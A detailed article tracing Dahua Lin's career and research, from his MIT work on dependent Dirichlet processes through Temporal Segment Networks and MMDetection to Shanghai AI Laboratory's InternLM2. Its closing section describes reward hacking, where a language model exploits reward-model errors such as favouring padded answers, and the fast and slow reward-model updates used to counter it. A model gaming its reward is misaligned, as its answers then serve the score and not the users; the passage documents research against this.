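# Dahua Lin: his career from MIT to CUHK, SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory

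## Education, the MIT doctorate and the years in Chicago

Dahua Lin (林达华) is a computer scientist who works on computer vision, the field of extracting information from images and video by computer. Most of his later work relies on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He is an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and a co-founder and executive director of SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed AI company, where he is chief scientist for AI infrastructure and large models. According to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page, he has also been director of CUHK's interdisciplinary AI research institute since April 2021 and leading scientist (领军科学家) at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, since November 2021.

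Lin studied electronic engineering and information science at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and graduated with a bachelor's degree in 2004. He then went to CUHK for a Master of Philosophy, a research degree, in the Multimedia Laboratory (MMLab) of Tang Xiaoou, who later co-founded SenseTime. He probably finished in 2006, the year given on his own homepage. SenseTime gives July 2006 and MMLab's *Alumni* page lists him as a student there from 2004 to 2006, but CUHK's *LIN Dahua* page gives 2007. According to his homepage, his thesis, on face recognition, won the engineering faculty's award for the best master's thesis.

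He interned at Microsoft Research's labs in Asia in 2004, Redmond in 2009 and Silicon Valley in 2010. He did the last two internships during his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which he completed in 2012 with John Fisher as his adviser.

### The thesis

Most video analysis at the time used a separate method for each task. In his thesis, *Generative modeling of dynamic visual scenes* (2012), Lin tried to build one probabilistic model for many tasks. A generative model describes a partly random process that produces data. Given a real video, one works backwards to infer what most plausibly produced it, including what moved and what stood in front of what. These inferences are the answers to the vision problems.

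Lin models a video as a stack of moving layers. Each layer has a region it covers, a template for its appearance and a flow that describes its motion. A depth order, which he calls the Z-order, determines which layers hide others when they combine into a frame.

Lin modelled appearance by combining a model of small image patches with a Markov random field, in which neighbouring parts of an image depend on each other. The patch model supplies the fine detail, while the field keeps the whole image coherent. To model motion, he introduced the "geometric flow", which describes the paths of many points through a shared geometric transformation that persists over time. It suits scenes such as a crowd walking towards one exit.

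The depth order was difficult to sample. It is a partial order, so some pairs of layers can stay unranked, but the ranked pairs have to be consistent, meaning that if A is in front of B and B is in front of C, then A is in front of C. Samplers usually explore the possibilities by making small random changes, but here a small change can easily break the consistency, so a sampler cannot move between valid orders this way. Lin's solution adds artificial intermediate states that let the sampler get from one valid order to another.

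He applied the model to removing noise from video, filling in missing parts, analysing collective motion and understanding scenes, and called the results promising. Both the appearance model and the motion model need to group data into clusters, which appear and disappear during a video. Lin had published a solution to this problem in 2010, and it became the best-known part of his doctoral work.

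### Mixture models that change over time

A mixture model is a statistical model that treats data as coming from several components, such as clusters or topics. For example, the positions and speeds of people in a railway station might come from a handful of streams, each with its own typical direction. In the classical version, the user has to choose the number of components beforehand, which is difficult when that number is unknown.

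The Dirichlet process avoids this because it is a probability distribution over mixtures that does not fix the number of components in advance. Each draw from it is a mixture with infinitely many components whose weights sum to one. The components get their parameters from a base distribution, and a number α, called the concentration, controls how evenly the weight spreads. Suppose data points arrive one at a time and $n-1$ of them are already in. The next one joins an existing component of size $m$ with probability $m/(\alpha+n-1)$, so larger components tend to attract more points. It starts a new component with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+n-1)$, which is never zero. With α = 1 and nine points so far, the tenth has a one in ten chance of starting a new component.

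All of this assumes that every data point comes from the same mixture, so their order carries no information. That is false for a crowd filmed over an hour. In *Construction of Dependent Dirichlet Processes based on Poisson Processes*, Lin, Grimson and Fisher (2010) wanted a sequence of mixtures, one per time step, in which each develops from the previous one but is still a Dirichlet process on its own.

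Their construction uses the Poisson process, which scatters points at random over a space so that the counts in non-overlapping regions are independent. This property is called complete randomness, and Poisson processes are the only point processes that have it. In the construction, each point has a location θ, which represents a component's parameters, and a positive weight $w$. If the points fall with density $\mu(d\theta)\,w^{-1}e^{-w}dw$, then dividing every weight by the total gives a draw from a Dirichlet process, written DP(μ). The total mass of μ is the concentration, and its shape is the base distribution.

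So one can do anything to the points that preserves complete randomness, renormalise, and end up with another Dirichlet process that depends on the old one. Lin and colleagues used three such operations:

- Subsampling deletes components. Each component survives with probability $q$, independently of the rest, and the survivors' weights scale up to sum to one again. The result follows DP($q\mu$).
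- Point transition moves components. Each component's parameters shift at random according to a rule $T$, while its weight stays as it was. The result follows DP($T\mu$).
- Superposition adds components. It blends independent Dirichlet processes in random proportions, and their measures μ simply add up.

Chaining them gives the central formula of the paper:

$$D_t = T(S_q(D_{t-1})) \oplus H_t$$

Each step deletes some components from the previous mixture ($S_q$), moves the rest ($T$), and mixes in ($\oplus$) a Dirichlet process $H_t$ of new components.

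If the survival probability is $q = 0.9$ and new components add a concentration of 1 at each step, a component lasts 10 steps on average, because its life span follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/(1-q)$. The total concentration obeys $\alpha_t = 0.9\,\alpha_{t-1} + 1$. Starting from 1, it climbs to 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and eventually settles at 10, where losing a tenth cancels the gain of 1. A concentration of 10 means that after 90 observations, the next one has a 10/100 chance of starting a new component; it is not the number of components. The link to past mixtures also fades, since the covariance between mixtures $n$ steps apart is at most $q^n$ times the variance, or about 0.35 times the variance for ten steps.

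Lin and colleagues could add, delete and move components in one framework. Caron, Davy and Doucet's 2007 scheme could add and delete components but not move them, and Ahmed and Xing's 2008 scheme could add and move them but had no explicit deletion. Foti and Williamson, in *A survey of non-exchangeable priors for Bayesian nonparametric models* (2012), saw less novelty in the chain, describing it as a recharacterisation of one variant of the 2007 scheme with a different method of inference. They also noted that the construction handles only discrete, ordered steps, so it does not suit spatial data, and that there is no obvious way to learn $q$ from the data, so the user has to find it by trial and error.

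### The experiments

Lin and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. The simulation started with two Gaussian clusters and ran for 80 phases. A new cluster appeared every 20 phases on average, each lasted 40 phases on average, and the centres drifted at random. Each active cluster produced 1,000 points per phase. They compared the method with a "dynamic finite mixture", whose centres could also drift but whose number of clusters stayed fixed at 2, 3 or 5. Over 20 repetitions, the two methods did about equally well whenever the fixed number was correct. The finite mixture merged distinct clusters when the number was too low and split single clusters when it was too high.

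They also varied $q$ and the amount of drift the model allowed. With $q$ = 0.1, the model kept creating new clusters instead of reusing old ones, and it did badly when data were scarce. With $q$ = 0.9, it could pool evidence across phases and gave more reliable estimates. Allowing too little drift kept the clusters too close to their old positions, while allowing too much made the model lose what it had learned.

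The crowd experiment used an hour of video from Grand Central Station in New York, 90,000 frames in all, cut into 60 one-minute phases. A tracker followed people through the hall, and a filter discarded obviously wrong tracks. From each phase the authors took 3,000 pairs of location and velocity at random. The algorithm found 37 flows of people over the hour, with 10 to 18 active at any one time. To compare models, the authors scored how well each one predicted data that it had not seen (higher is better):

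| Model | Components | Score on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' method | about 12 active on average | −3.34 |
| Dynamic finite mixture | 10 | −6.71 |
| Dynamic finite mixture | 20 | −5.09 |
| Dynamic finite mixture | 30 | −3.99 |
| Dynamic finite mixture | 40 | −3.49 |
| Dynamic finite mixture | 50 | −3.34 |

The finite mixture needed 50 components to catch up.

In the last experiment, the authors looked for research topics in 3,014 papers published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* between January 1990 and May 2010. They measured how much the papers' index terms overlapped, used this to represent each paper as 12 numbers, and ran the algorithm with one phase per year. Neural networks appeared early and then faded, while image segmentation and motion estimation persisted. The experiment illustrates the algorithm more than it tests it, since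 there was no right answer to check against and no competing method.

The results are good evidence that a flexible number of components works better than a wrong fixed number, but much weaker evidence that this construction works better than other flexible ones, because the experiments did not include any of those. The synthetic data also followed the model's assumptions about how clusters appear, drift and disappear, which favored the model.

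### The award

The paper won an Outstanding Student Paper Award at the 2010 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), one of the main conferences in machine learning. According to the official list, *NIPS 2010 Awards*, Lin, Grimson and Fisher shared the honour with Indraneel Mukherjee and Robert Schapire, who had written on multiclass boosting. CUHK and Lin himself call it the best student paper award, which suggests that only one paper won. Some sources wrongly call it the "best paper" award.

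Lin is the paper's first author and gave the recorded talk, *Construction of Dependent Dirichlet Processes* (2011). On his homepage, he says he proposed the construction. During his doctorate, he received outstanding reviewer awards from the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2009 and 2011.

### An objection to the sampler

Using the model requires working out what yesterday's data imply about today's mixture. In equation 19, Lin and colleagues state that today's mixture is again a single Dirichlet process, in which each old component is weighted by its number of past observations multiplied by $q$. Shouyuan Chen argued in slides for a presentation of the paper that this is false.

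His argument needs only one observation. Suppose it came from component φ. Before the next step, φ either survives or disappears. If it survives, which happens with probability $q$, the observation counts in full and the next mixture follows $DP(\mu+\delta_\phi)$, where $\delta_\phi$ is one unit of weight on φ. If it disappears, the observation tells us nothing and the next mixture follows $DP(\mu)$. Putting the two cases together gives

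$$q\,DP(\mu+\delta_\phi) + (1-q)\,DP(\mu),$$

whereas equation 19 amounts to $DP(\mu+q\,\delta_\phi)$. The correct answer is a mixture of two Dirichlet processes, and such a mixture is not itself a Dirichlet process.

The gap is small with one observation, but it can grow. Suppose again that $q$ = 0.9, with no new components or movement, and that 100 observations all came from one component, while everything else has a concentration of 9 after the deletions. Equation 19 gives the old component a weight of 90 against 9, so the next observation comes from it with probability 0.91. The correct probability is 0.83, because there is a 10% chance that the component is gone and a 90% chance that it is alive with a weight of 100 against 9. Worse, equation 19 makes it nearly certain that the component is still there and still large, despite the 10% chance that it is gone.

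Chen's argument looks correct, and Lin and colleagues come close to it a few lines later. They note that an old component must have survived if a new observation is assigned to it, and in equation 22 they then count the component's past observations in full. That step does not follow from equation 19 by the ordinary rules.

However, the objection applies only to the sampler, the algorithm that fits the model to data. The three operations and the chain are unaffected, and each $D_t$ is still a Dirichlet process before any data come in. The experimental scores still measure what the algorithm achieved, but that algorithm was an approximation, and the authors presented it as exact.

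Chen had two further complaints. The first was that the sampler only moves forward through time, so it cannot use later data to correct its earlier estimates. The second, which is about elegance more than correctness, was that the Poisson machinery is unnecessary because one can derive the same operations directly from the definition of the Dirichlet process.

Lin and Fisher's next paper on the subject, *Coupling Nonparametric Mixtures via Latent Dirichlet Processes* (2012), does not discuss the objection, but its sampler avoids the mistake. The model links several groups of data, such as the papers from different years of a conference, by letting each group inherit components from shared sources. For every component and every group, the sampler keeps a yes-or-no variable for whether the group inherited the component. The variable is set to yes if the group has data from that component; otherwise,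 the sampler compares the probabilities of the two values. If the prior odds are even and the component has a weight of 10, against 10 for everything else from the same source, one observation from elsewhere in that source halves the odds of inheritance, and a second brings them down to about a quarter. This separates the cases as Chen asked, but in a different model, so it does not repair the 2010 algorithm as published.

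Changyou Chen, Wray Buntine and Nan Ding took the same approach in *Theory of Dependent Hierarchical Normalized Random Measures* (2012), which extends Lin's operations to a wider family of processes. They proved a formula for the probability, given the data, that a component survived. This probability is one if any data point belongs to that component.

Others kept using the original formulation. Campbell and colleagues, in *Dynamic Clustering via Asymptotics of the Dependent Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2013), built a fast clustering method on Lin's chain and cited its explicit posterior as an important benefit. *Object-based World Modeling in Semi-Static Environments with Dependent Dirichlet-Process Mixtures* (2015) applies the chain to tracking objects in surroundings that change occasionally, and old clusters also return there with weights that shrink according to their chance of survival.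 Using the original formulation may do little harm in a fast approximate method.

Statisticians still use random deletion to make related Dirichlet processes. In *Dependent Dirichlet processes via thinning*, D'Angelo, Nipoti and Ongaro (2025) randomly remove some of the random variables that generate the weights. Components that two groups share can then have different weights in each, whereas components that survive Lin's subsampling keep their relative weights.

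### Chicago

In September 2012 Lin became a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a graduate institute for computer science, where he stayed until August 2014. The publications that CUHK lists from this period continue both lines of research from his doctorate.

In computer vision, he wrote *Holistic Scene Understanding for 3D Object Detection with RGBD Cameras* with Sanja Fidler and Raquel Urtasun for ICCV 2013. Object detection means locating each object in an image and identifying its kind. In three dimensions, it also means locating the objects in space, and RGBD cameras help by recording distance as well as colour. At the same conference, he and Jianxiong Xiao presented a model of how outdoor scenes are laid out.

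In 2013 Lin published a NIPS paper as sole author on learning mixture models as data arrive, without fixing the number of components in advance. It replaces random sampling with a variational approximation, which turns the fitting into an optimisation problem. Speed was a concern for such models, as the 2010 simulation had needed 5,000 sampling iterations for every phase. In August 2014 he returned to CUHK as an assistant professor, where he gradually moved away from this kind of mathematical modelling.

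## Vision research at CUHK and the OpenMMLab software

Lin held a post in CUHK's Department of Information Engineering. SenseTime says he was promoted to associate professor in August 2020. He also directs the university's joint laboratory with SenseTime. The Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence's *Professor Dahua LIN* lists him as the centre's co-director since 2020.

Lin did his research in CUHK's Multimedia Lab (MMLab), where he had been a master's student. Tang Xiaoou set up the lab in July 2001, and an undated CUHK exhibition page lists five faculty members and more than 40 doctoral students. Its homepage reports 33 papers at the 2019 CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. CUHK's *Building a more intelligent world with AI* (2022) describes Lin as leading the lab. It is unclear who leads it now, since the homepage names no head and its latest news is from May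 2019.

Lin has served on the editorial board of the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. He has also been an area chair, overseeing reviews for a batch of submissions, at ECCV 2018, CVPR 2019 and 2021, AAAI 2020, ACM Multimedia 2018 and the British Machine Vision Conference in 2018 and 2019. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) also lists ICCV in a 2024 Chinese biography of him.

### The turn to deep learning

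Lin told CUHK that the result of the 2012 ImageNet competition convinced him of deep learning. Teams in the annual competition wrote programs to recognise what was in photographs. The winners' error rate had stayed at about 26% until that year, when a University of Toronto team used deep learning to cut it to 16%. Lin's own papers did not switch to deep learning immediately, and he was still publishing on mixture models in 2013.

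CUHK also says that after Lin joined MMLab, he led it to become the first group in Hong Kong to adopt deep learning. This probably gives him too much credit, since SenseTime says its co-founder Xu Bing became a doctoral student at MMLab in August 2012, two years before Lin returned, and did deep learning research there.

Drawing on a recent interview, the journalist Zhou Lei (周蕾, 2026) reports in *商汤20%资源投入背后的逻辑* that Lin's early first-author papers usually had 20 or 30 equations, but that after 2013 the number fell to five at most. By this account, he had stopped judging work by the beauty of its proofs and started asking whether it made a practical difference. The 2010 paper on Dirichlet processes has at least 22 numbered equations, which fits the description of his early papers. The best-known video paper from his early years back at CUHK has three, although he was not its first author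 and some later papers from his group have more.

### Temporal Segment Networks

That paper is about action recognition, which means identifying what people are doing in a video. By 2016 deep networks were far ahead of older methods on photographs but had no clear lead on video. A common design, the two-stream network, applied one network to a single frame and another to a short stack of optical flow, which records how each pixel moves between frames. Both inputs cover only an instant, but an action like a long jump has a run-up, a take-off and a landing, and a frame from the run-up looks like ordinary running. Other groups used 64 to 120 consecutive frames, but this took a lot of computation and still left out most of a long video.

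Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Segment Networks*, started from the fact that neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so processing all of them is mostly wasted effort. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the video into $K$ segments of equal length. They used $K = 3$.
2. Pick one short snippet $T_k$ at random from each segment.
3. Run the same network, with the same weights $W$, on every snippet. This gives a score $F_i(T_k; W)$ for each action $i$.
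4. Average the scores across the snippets and convert the averages into probabilities:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_i(T_k; W), \qquad P(i) = \frac{e^{G_i}}{\sum_j e^{G_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right action for the whole video, whereas earlier two-stream networks were trained on each snippet separately. Suppose there are only two actions, long jump and running, and the clip shows a long jump. The run-up scores 1 for long jump and 3 for running, the take-off 4 and 1, and the landing 4 and 0.5. The run-up alone gives long jump a probability of just 0.12, so training on that snippet would adjust the weights strongly towards labelling footage of running as a long jump. Averaged over the three snippets, the scores are 3 and 1.5, which give long jump a probability of 0.82, so the adjustment is much smaller.

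Training takes little computation because the amount depends on $K$, not on the length of the video. At 25 frames per second, a ten-second clip has 250 frames and a ten-minute video has 15,000, but each training pass uses three snippets from either. The snippets are chosen at random, so repeated passes cover more of the video. Training on UCF101, one of the two test collections, took about two hours for the frame network and nine for the motion network on four graphics cards. Testing a video took more computation than a training pass, with 25 samples per video for each network and ten cropped or mirrored versions of each sample.

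UCF101 has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, and HMDB51 has 6,766 clips of 51 actions. Wang and colleagues reached 94.2% accuracy on UCF101 and 69.4% on HMDB51, which were leading results in 2016. The best earlier methods in their comparison reached 93.1% and 65.5%. A longer version of the paper, *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2017), raised the results to 94.9% and 71.0%.

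The segments account for only part of the gain. On one of UCF101's three splits into training and test data, a two-stream network with a modern architecture scored 90.0%. Better training practices, such as starting the motion network from weights learned on photographs, raised this to 92.0%, and adding the segments raised it to 93.5%. Averaging the snippets' scores also mattered, since taking the highest score instead gave 91.6%, which was worse than using no segments.

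The paper also includes images generated to show what the networks had learned about five of the actions. For diving, the network trained on single frames produced mainly water and diving platforms, while the one trained with segments produced people in various diving poses. This suggests that the single-frame network had partly learned to recognise the scenery, though a few pictures are weak evidence.

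Lin is the fifth of seven authors. The first, Limin Wang, was at ETH Zurich, and the second, Yuanjun Xiong, was at CUHK and hosted the code on his GitHub account.

Lin is the last author, usually the supervisor's position, of two influential papers from 2018. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan, Xiong and Lin, 2018) presents a method that recognises actions from the positions of body joints, using a graph that links each joint to its neighbours on the skeleton and to itself in the next frame. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that learns visual features without human labels by treating each of 1.2 million photographs as its own class. This method reached 46.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

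### Competitions

The segment method also won the video classification track of the 2016 ActivityNet challenge, against 23 other teams. Lin lists this on his homepage among the results of CUHK teams that he supervised or co-supervised:

- **ImageNet 2016:** first place in object detection in both images and video, and third in image classification. Lin co-supervised these teams, and he supervised the development of PolyNet, which he describes as the best-performing single network until June 2017.
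- **ActivityNet 2016 and 2017:** first place in video classification in 2016, then second place in three tracks the next year.
- **COCO 2018 and 2019:** first place in the object detection track both times.

COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. In 2019 the group came first among entries "without using external data", according to Lin's homepage, though CUHK calls it the champion without that qualification. The 2018 win mattered more in the long run because the team released its code.

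### How MMDetection works

The code became MMDetection, a toolbox for object detection and for instance segmentation, which also traces the outline of each object. Detectors are complicated, and small differences in implementation can change the results, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was better or just better tuned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *MMDetection*, divided detectors into interchangeable parts:

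- The backbone turns the image into feature maps, grids of numbers that describe what is in each area. A typical choice is ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers.
- The neck refines or rearranges these maps. For example, a feature pyramid network combines coarse and fine maps, which helps with objects of different sizes.
- The heads make the predictions. In a single-stage detector, a dense head predicts the boxes and names of objects directly, at every location on the maps. In a two-stage detector, the dense head only proposes regions that may contain an object. Another part, the extractor, then collects the features of each region, and a second head names the object and corrects its box. A mask head can add the outline.

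The user chooses the parts in a configuration file. Replacing ResNet-50 with the deeper ResNet-101 in the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN takes a file like this:

```python
_base_ = './faster-rcnn_r50_fpn_1x_coco.py'
model = dict(
    backbone=dict(
        depth=101,
        init_cfg=dict(type='Pretrained',
                      checkpoint='torchvision://resnet101')))
```

The first line inherits all the settings of the ResNet-50 version, and the rest change the depth and the starting weights. The neck and heads stay the same because both backbones produce maps with the same numbers of channels. Switching to the smaller ResNet-18 would also require changing the neck's input sizes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raised the detector's accuracy score from 36.4 to 38.5.

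Training is modular too. The basic loop only runs the model repeatedly, and everything else is done through hooks, which are functions that the user attaches to fixed points such as the start of training or the end of each pass through the data. For example, users can save a copy of the model after every pass by attaching a function to the point called `after_train_epoch`, without changing the loop. The loop is not specific to detection, so it also works for tasks such as image classification.

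### The benchmark

Chen and colleagues compared MMDetection with three other toolboxes on the same hardware, using the latest code for each. The table gives their results for Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines objects, and RetinaNet, a single-stage detector. Accuracy is average precision on COCO, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places their boxes precisely.

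| Detector | Toolbox | Box accuracy | Memory (GB) | Images per second in use | Training, seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | MMDetection | 37.4 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 0.430 |
| Mask R-CNN | maskrcnn-benchmark | 37.8 | 3.3 | 12.1 | 0.436 |
| Mask R-CNN | Detectron | 37.8 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 0.744 |
| Mask R-CNN | SimpleDet | 37.1 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 0.646 |
| RetinaNet | MMDetection | 35.8 | 3.4 | 13.1 | 0.285 |
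| RetinaNet | maskrcnn-benchmark | 36.0 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 0.275 |
| RetinaNet | Detectron | 35.4 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 0.552 |
| RetinaNet | SimpleDet | 35.6 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 0.565 |

The paper labels the training column as steps per second, but this must be a mistake, because elsewhere it gives the same 0.430 for Mask R-CNN as seconds per step. Lower numbers therefore mean faster training. The standard schedule is 12 passes through COCO's roughly 118,000 training images, 16 at a time, or about 88,700 steps. On this schedule, Mask R-CNN would take about 10.6 hours to train in MMDetection and 18.3 in Detectron.

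MMDetection trained much faster than Detectron and SimpleDet and at about the same speed as maskrcnn-benchmark, which used less memory and was slightly more accurate at predicting bounding boxes. MMDetection's main advantage was that it supported more methods and features. Of the 26 listed in the MMDetection paper, it officially supported 25, SimpleDet eight, maskrcnn-benchmark seven and Detectron five. However, MMDetection's developers chose the list, and it includes methods from Lin's group, such as Hybrid Task Cascade and Libra R-CNN.

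They also used the toolbox to compare loss functions, the formulas that measure a detector's errors during training. Doubling the weight of the standard formula for box positions raised accuracy from 36.4 to 36.9. The best of the newer formulas reached 37.4, so doubling the weight of the standard one achieved about half of that gain. Libra R-CNN's own formula reached 37.2, only 0.3 above a very simple alternative at its best setting. Such a toolbox is useful because these comparisons are easy when all the methods share the same code.

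### From one toolbox to OpenMMLab

The MMDetection repository was created on GitHub on 22 August 2018, and MMLab announced the COCO win and the code release that September. The toolbox grew into OpenMMLab, a family of vision software that shares MMEngine for training and evaluation and MMCV for common operations. According to the project, OpenMMLab was first released in October 2018 and has more than 30 libraries, 300 algorithms and 2,000 pre-trained models. MMAction2, its video library, includes Temporal Segment Networks. Shanghai AI Laboratory later became the project's host.

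MMDetection is still popular. On 28 October 2026, Star History's *open-mmlab/mmdetection* page showed about 33,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), 9,800 copies of the repository and 453 contributors. The package host Cloudsmith lists about 52,800 downloads a week on an undated page, probably from late 2025 judging by its star count. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there are probably far fewer users than downloads.

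HKU credits Lin with starting OpenMMLab in 2018, and he supervised the team whose code began the project. The MMDetection paper lists 25 authors from 13 institutions, including SenseTime and Microsoft, with Kai Chen of CUHK first and Lin last. The project's description on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, credits "researchers and engineers from various colleges and companies". Lin's role was therefore to start and lead the project, while students, engineers and outside volunteers did most of the programming.

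### Maintenance

MMDetection no longer appears to be actively maintained. *open-mmlab / mmdetection*, a statistics page from around the start of 2025, lists 53 releases, the latest being version 3.3.0 on 5 January 2024, and 1,712 open issues. ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, still gave 21 August 2024 as the date of the last code change a year later. Star History recorded no changes in the last week of its October 2026 data. The owners had not archived the repository as of August 2025.

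In June 2024 a user wrote on the project's discussion board that development seemed to have stopped at the end of December. *MMdetection is not supported anymore*, a 2025 blog post, quotes this comment and declares the whole family of tools at the end of its life. That goes too far, because a copy of OpenMMLab's GitHub page shows updates to MMCV in January 2026 and to MMAction2 and Amphion, an audio generation toolkit, in March.

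## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the InternLM language models

Lin's work on language models is associated with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory at the World AI Conference on 11 July 2020, according to He's *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (2020). *Profile*, published by MERICS, a German think tank on China, lists the laboratory among China's "New R&D Institutes". It notes that such state-backed laboratories are among the leaders of advanced AI development in China, whereas large technology companies drive it in the United States.

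Tang Xiaoou, in whose lab Lin had been a master's student, directed the laboratory until his death on 15 December 2023. His successor is Zhou Bowen, who previously held senior AI posts at IBM and the online retailer JD.com. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* dates his directorship from 1 April 2024, while MERICS gives July. The July date may refer to his inaugural speech at that year's World AI Conference, where he called for more of the money spent on AI to go to safety.

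### Lin's posts

CUHK signed a cooperation agreement with the laboratory on 6 January 2021. The agreement led to the CUHK Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which Lin directs. SenseTime dates his post from April 2021, but the institute was inaugurated on 27 September (CUHK, 2021), so he probably took charge while it was still being set up. The institute brings together staff from engineering, science and medicine. At the inauguration, Tang described it as the laboratory's base in the region around Hong Kong, Macao and Guangdong.

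That November Lin also became a leading scientist at the laboratory, in a dual appointment alongside his university post. In a 2024 biography, HKU also lists Qiao Yu, a co-author of the Temporal Segment Networks paper, as a leading scientist at the laboratory. HKU says Lin was then leading OpenXLab, the laboratory's collection of open-source projects. OpenMMLab is part of it, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab Releases OpenXLab*.

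Lin probably still holds both posts. SenseTime listed them on its website in April 2026, and CUHK's undated *People* page lists him first under "Director and Deputy Director". Company biographies can be out of date, but he also co-authored the laboratory's main model papers in August 2025 and March 2026.

### From INTERN to InternLM

On 25 November 2021 the laboratory, SenseTime, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong University released INTERN (书生), which CUHK's *News* describes as a general vision system. It was meant to handle many vision tasks, whereas the usual practice was to train a separate model for each. The laboratory later reused the name for its language models.

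A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the second generation of the laboratory's InternLM series, which it developed with SenseTime, CUHK and Fudan University. The released versions have 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each version was trained on 2.0 to 2.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The design follows Meta's LLaMA so that software written for LLaMA would work with it.

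The report has 100 authors. The first 97 are listed roughly alphabetically, followed by Qiu Xipeng, Qiao Yu and Lin. This order suggests that the three had senior roles, but it does not show who devised any particular method. Since June 2023 Lin has also chaired a working group on large-model standards at the IEEE, an engineering association.

### How the reward model works

Predicting text is not the same as answering questions well. Cai and colleagues therefore trained InternLM2 on 10 million examples of instructions and answers, and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. RLHF usually goes like this:

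1. People compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one.
2. These comparisons train a second network, the reward model, to give any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model stands in for the human judges, who could never rate every answer that training produces. If it gives two answers the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

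$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

People want answers to be both helpful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. If someone asks how a certain poison works, a judge looking for helpfulness may prefer a detailed explanation, while a judge looking for harmlessness may prefer an answer that leaves out most of the detail. A reward model trained on both judges' preferences, without labels showing which goal each one reflects, gets contradictory examples. Meta's Llama 2 used a separate reward model for each goal, but every extra model makes training slower and more expensive.

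Cai and colleagues used one reward model and set the standard it applies with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. Under a helpfulness prompt, the detailed answer might score 2 and the cautious one −1, which gives a 95% probability that people prefer the detailed answer. Under a harmlessness prompt, the scores might be 0 and 1, and the probability falls to 27%. The reward model can follow such prompts because it starts from the language model that has already learned to follow instructions. It then trains on up to 2.4 million comparisons, which also cover poetry, summaries, code and mathematics.

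In step 3, the software adds a prompt suited to the type of question before the reward model scores the answer. The language model is never given this prompt. The developers still have to decide which prompt suits a question like the one about poison, so the method does not really settle the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

They also changed the formula for the reward model's errors so that easy comparisons would not dominate its training:

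$$L = -\left(1-2\max\left(0,\,P_{i,j}-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2 \log P_{i,j}$$

Here $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred. A comparison with $P_{i,j} = 0.6$ counts about five times as much as one with $P_{i,j} = 0.9$ under the ordinary formula, $-\log P_{i,j}$, and about 78 times as much under the new one. A further penalty keeps the scores between −5 and 5, so the team did not have to retune the rest of the training whenever it updated the reward model.

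### Repeated rounds against reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained against it tends to exploit the errors in that approximation, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher, the language model may learn to pad everything it writes.

Cai and colleagues dealt with this by training in three rounds and updating the reward model along the way. This is the "online" part of the method, which they call conditional online RLHF, or COOL RLHF. The updates came from two sources:

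- **The fast path** fixes specific problems. After each round, the team looked for signs of reward hacking and built comparisons between answers from early and late in that round to expose the pattern. They found that 20 to 100 such comparisons were enough to largely stop a given pattern.
- **The slow path** improves the reward model in general. Professional annotators compared answers from different stages of training, including the most recent ones. Because this takes time, each round used whatever labels were ready when it began.

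The fast path takes little effort, but it only works on tricks that somebody notices. The slow path can catch subtler problems because people judge the kinds of answers that the newest models produce.

### What the tests found

Cai and colleagues tested the system prompts by training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, one with the prompts and one without. They then measured how often each version picked the answer that people had preferred or, in mathematics, the correct answer. Guessing would score about 50%.

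| Test data | Without prompts (%) | With prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, first set | 73.26 | 75.10 |
| Helpfulness, second set | 64.45 | 66.98 |
| Harmlessness | 72.48 | 73.19 |
| Summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 |
| Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 |
| Mathematics | 72.11 | 77.18 |

The prompts helped everywhere but helped least on harmlessness, even though Cai and colleagues gave the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as their main reason for needing them. They seem to have been more useful for distinguishing between kinds of task. UltraRM, another group's reward model, did show this conflict between goals. It scored 75.02% on the first helpfulness set but only 37.02% on harmlessness, so it usually picked the more harmful answer. InternLM2's reward model avoided this even without the prompts, presumably because its training data covered both goals.

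The next table shows the 20-billion-parameter chat model before and after RLHF. Win rates are against a baseline model.

| Test | Judge | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 8.0 | 21.8 |
| CompassArena (win rate, %) | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.2 | 31.4 |
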